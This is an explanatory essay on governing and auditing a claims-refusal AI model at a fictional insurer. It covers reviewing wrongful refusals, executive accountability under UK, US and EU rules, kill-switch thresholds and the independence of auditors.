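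Changing the training target can make a large difference, as it did for the hospital software that had predicted spending instead of illness. The insurer should train the new model on doctors' judgements, because training it on the insurer's past decisions would teach it to repeat the old refusals. The suspension will produce thousands of these judgements, but only for patients the old model would have refused, so the doctors should also judge a random sample of the others.

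A new model may achieve little if managers still gain from every refusal. The insurer would do better to rank managers on error rates from blind re-review, counting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, than on how many of their refusals patients overturn on appeal, because a manager could lower that number by making appeals harder. It can also test whether the old rankings were part of the cause by changing them in half its regions a few months before the rest.

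### Why all 9,840 refusals need a review

The doctors sampled 400 of the 9,840 unappealed refusals and judged 120 of them (30 per cent) wrong. The insurer might offer to correct those 120 and do better in future. But the other 9,440 files probably contain about 2,830 more wrongful refusals, and the sample does not show which ones they are.

No blanket decision would be fair. If the insurer left all 9,440 refusals in place, it would knowingly deny about 2,830 people cover they were owed. If it reversed them all, it would pay for about 6,600 stays that did not qualify. If it paid every patient $6,000, or 30 per cent of the price of a stay, it would overpay most of them and underpay everyone it had wrongly refused.

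Reading the files is cheap by comparison. If one doctor spent 15 minutes on each, at $200 an hour, the review would cost $472,000, or about $170 for each wrongful refusal it found. Even if only 1 per cent of the refusals were wrong, finding each one would cost about $5,000, a quarter of the price of the stay. Having a second doctor check every file would double these costs.

The doctors might start with the files of recent stroke patients, for whom therapy may still help, and then review the most expensive stays, where errors seem to be more common. They should not use price to decide which files to skip. They should also read the 108 refusals upheld on appeal, because the insurer was judging its own decisions.

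The insurer should review every case without waiting for a request. Inviting patients by letter to reapply would be a poor substitute, because only 18 per cent appealed the first time, and those who could not manage an appeal then may not manage a new application now. Some patients will no longer benefit from therapy, so the insurer will have to refund those who paid for their own care and compensate others, including the families of people who have died.

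### What an executive should be able to answer

An executive can be responsible for a model without being able to follow its calculations. The table lists questions she should still be able to answer, with honest answers for the insurer after the audit.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the system for? | "Approving stays that meet our coverage criteria and refusing the rest." |
| What did the developers train it to predict? | "Cost, which is not what we promised to decide by." |
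| How often is it wrong? | "About 42 per cent of refusals and 5 per cent of approvals." |
| Whom does it harm? | "Among patients who qualify, we refuse those with expensive stays about four times as often as the others." |
| Who can stop it? | "The head of claims, on the same day, without asking the vendor." |
| What would make her stop it? | "Ten or more wrongful refusals in our monthly blind re-review of 100." |

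The insurer has to choose the rule for stopping the system. If exactly 5 per cent of refusals were wrong, a limit of ten would stop the system unnecessarily about once every three years. If 15 per cent were wrong, the same limit would have about a 94 per cent chance of catching the problem in any given month. A stricter limit would catch more problems but cause more false alarms.

The auditor should put these questions to several executives separately. If the head of claims and the head of technology each think the other can stop the system, probably nobody can. For even better evidence, the auditor can run a drill by asking the head of claims to switch off automatic refusals for an hour on a quiet morning and watching what happens to incoming requests.

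British regulators have discussed how well executives need to understand AI models. In oral evidence to MPs on the Treasury Committee, published in October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee accepted that nobody fully understands what happens inside such models. He thought the level of understanding required should depend on the risk and be "almost full" where the risk is material. He also listed ways of limiting risk without full understanding, such as testing a model, comparing it with a simplified version and having a kill switch.

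David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, told the same hearing that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. But he also said that a firm should understand what it is deploying "or" what it is seeking to achieve, and should be able to measure the results. By that standard, an executive who could answer the questions in the table would be in a fairly good position, even if she could not explain why the model had refused a particular patient. At the start of the audit, the insurer's executives could have answered only the question about purpose.

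### Personal responsibility in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can take action against her personally if she fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in those areas. The regulators have not created a separate post for AI, so if the insurer were British, the executive in charge of claims could be responsible for a model that refuses claims. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that she could avoid responsibility by blaming the head of IT.

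It is hard to know what counts as a reasonable step. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool after good test results, knowing that it has some limitations. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. It gives 95 per cent of customers the same result as before, but fails badly for the other 5 per cent. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the question open.

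That seems too generous without knowing what the manager did after the launch. At the fictional insurer's volume, a 5 per cent failure rate would affect 5,000 people a year. She took reasonable steps if she had doctors checking a random sample each month and a way to correct mistakes. But if she looked only at waiting times, she had no way to find out about those 5,000 people, even though she knew the tool could fail.

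According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Treasury Committee's January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that could harm customers.

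The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, followed in July. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no participating firm wanted to change the principle that senior managers are accountable, but many were unsure how to comply as AI systems became more autonomous. The review kept the regime and recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps. It also argued that personal accountability could deter firms from treating penalties as a cost of doing business. That deterrent matters when a system's mistakes save the company money. A company that gains $59 million from wrongful refusals might accept a $10 million fine, but its head of claims would not want to lose her career.

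The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It is meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI, and it gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the guidance's three main subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

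The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline but may not have answered its question. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA has at least been consistent about who is responsible. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's November reminder that firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory duties when they use AI agents.

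Enforcement is harder to predict. Geale told MPs in 2025 that the FCA had acted against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own black-box algorithm, but that he knew of no similar intervention specifically over AI. A year later, Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected action over failings the regulator had detected at more than 200 firms. The FCA was also proposing that firms only notify it of some senior appointments that now need its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that this will let unsuitable people into those posts.

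### American guidance and directors' duties

American bank regulators have a useful test, called effective challenge, of whether anyone can question a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. A medical director whose bonus depends on the insurer's savings would lack the independence, and an outside statistician who reported to a junior manager would lack the standing.

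In April 2026, guidance SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, a letter from 2011. It keeps the principle of effective challenge and adds that banks should watch for conflicts of interest, such as different incentives for the teams that build models and the teams that check them. Under it, banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. It does not require every model to be explainable, and for models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

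However, the guidance is a weak source of duties. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the language model that reviewed requests in the previous section. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another regulator that issued the guidance, announced plans to ask banks for information about their use of such systems.

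Even within its scope, the guidance might not cover the insurer's main problem. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 letter referred more broadly to adverse consequences. A wrongful refusal that saves the insurer $20,000 has no adverse financial consequence for it unless somebody sues or a regulator steps in. Because the insurer is not a bank, it could use the idea of effective challenge without adopting the narrow definition.

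Company directors have a more general duty of oversight. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, this duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case and later decisions. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. In 2023, a lower Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have oversight duties.

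Deciding claims is as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so *Marchand* should worry a board that saw only savings figures. But these cases are hard to win, because shareholders must show bad faith and not just poor judgement. Any damages normally go to the company, so a patient who went without therapy would get nothing from them. The audit may change the directors' position more than any earlier event, because until then they could argue that nobody had told them about the wrongful refusals. Once the findings are in the minutes, continuing to refuse patients in the same way looks like a conscious decision.

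### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit as too poor.

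The court ruled that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is similar to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This rule would have defeated Idaho's blanket claim of trade secrecy over its disability budgets.

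An honest answer would embarrass the fictional insurer, which would have to tell the stroke patient that the software predicted a cost of $31,400, above the cut-off. She could then point out that the coverage criteria do not mention cost. A letter citing her "limited potential to benefit from therapy" would not describe the principles the software had applied.

This GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone, so the insurer could argue that it doesn't apply because a nurse confirmed the refusal. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may therefore still cover the refusal if the nurse took under two minutes and never opened the medical file.

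Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which people play a real part. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses that the act lists as high-risk, which may not include refusing a rehabilitation stay. People may also struggle to rely on Article 86 before the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

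Neither law requires the decision to be right, so an insurer could comply by accurately explaining to 5,000 patients why its software wrongly refused them.

### How much an audit opinion is worth

An insurer that has failed one audit may commission another and publish only the favorable findings. Before trusting an auditor's opinion, a reader should find out who paid for it, who chose the questions, and how much work the auditor did to answer them.

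Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as breaking the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

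The hiring company pymetrics paid about $104,000 to the university of the researchers who audited it, and some pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper. These ties do not make the result wrong. The researchers had secured the right to publish an unfavourable result and described their methods openly, but no outsider chose them or set their fee.

The scope of that audit was probably a bigger limitation than the money. The researchers checked whether the company kept its promise to follow the four-fifths rule, but not whether the games it asked applicants to play could identify good employees. A lottery should also satisfy the rule, because it gives every group the same chance. The fictional insurer could likewise exploit a narrow scope by asking an auditor only whether it refuses men and women at similar rates, and it might pass even with 42 per cent of its refusals wrong.

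New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when legislators make audits compulsory but leave the important choices to the companies. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers using certain automated hiring tools must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the tool but can accept a fee from the employer. The main calculation is

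impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, and found only 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

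The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

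Accountants distinguish between levels of assurance, and AI auditors could usefully do the same. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that an organisation met its criteria. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor typically concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a failure. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out specified checks and reports the results without giving an opinion. New York's hiring audits resemble the last kind, because the auditor can calculate the ratios without judging whether they are acceptable.

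If an audit finds no mistakes, the reader should ask how many cases the auditor read. An auditor would need to read about 60 randomly chosen refusals without finding a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below the insurer's 5 per cent pass mark.

For its next audit, the insurer's board could ask a regulator or a patients' organisation to choose the auditor, and agree the fee before testing begins. The contract should let the auditor add questions and publish the results without the insurer's permission. The executive who bought the system should have no say in any of this, though she will have to answer the auditor's questions.
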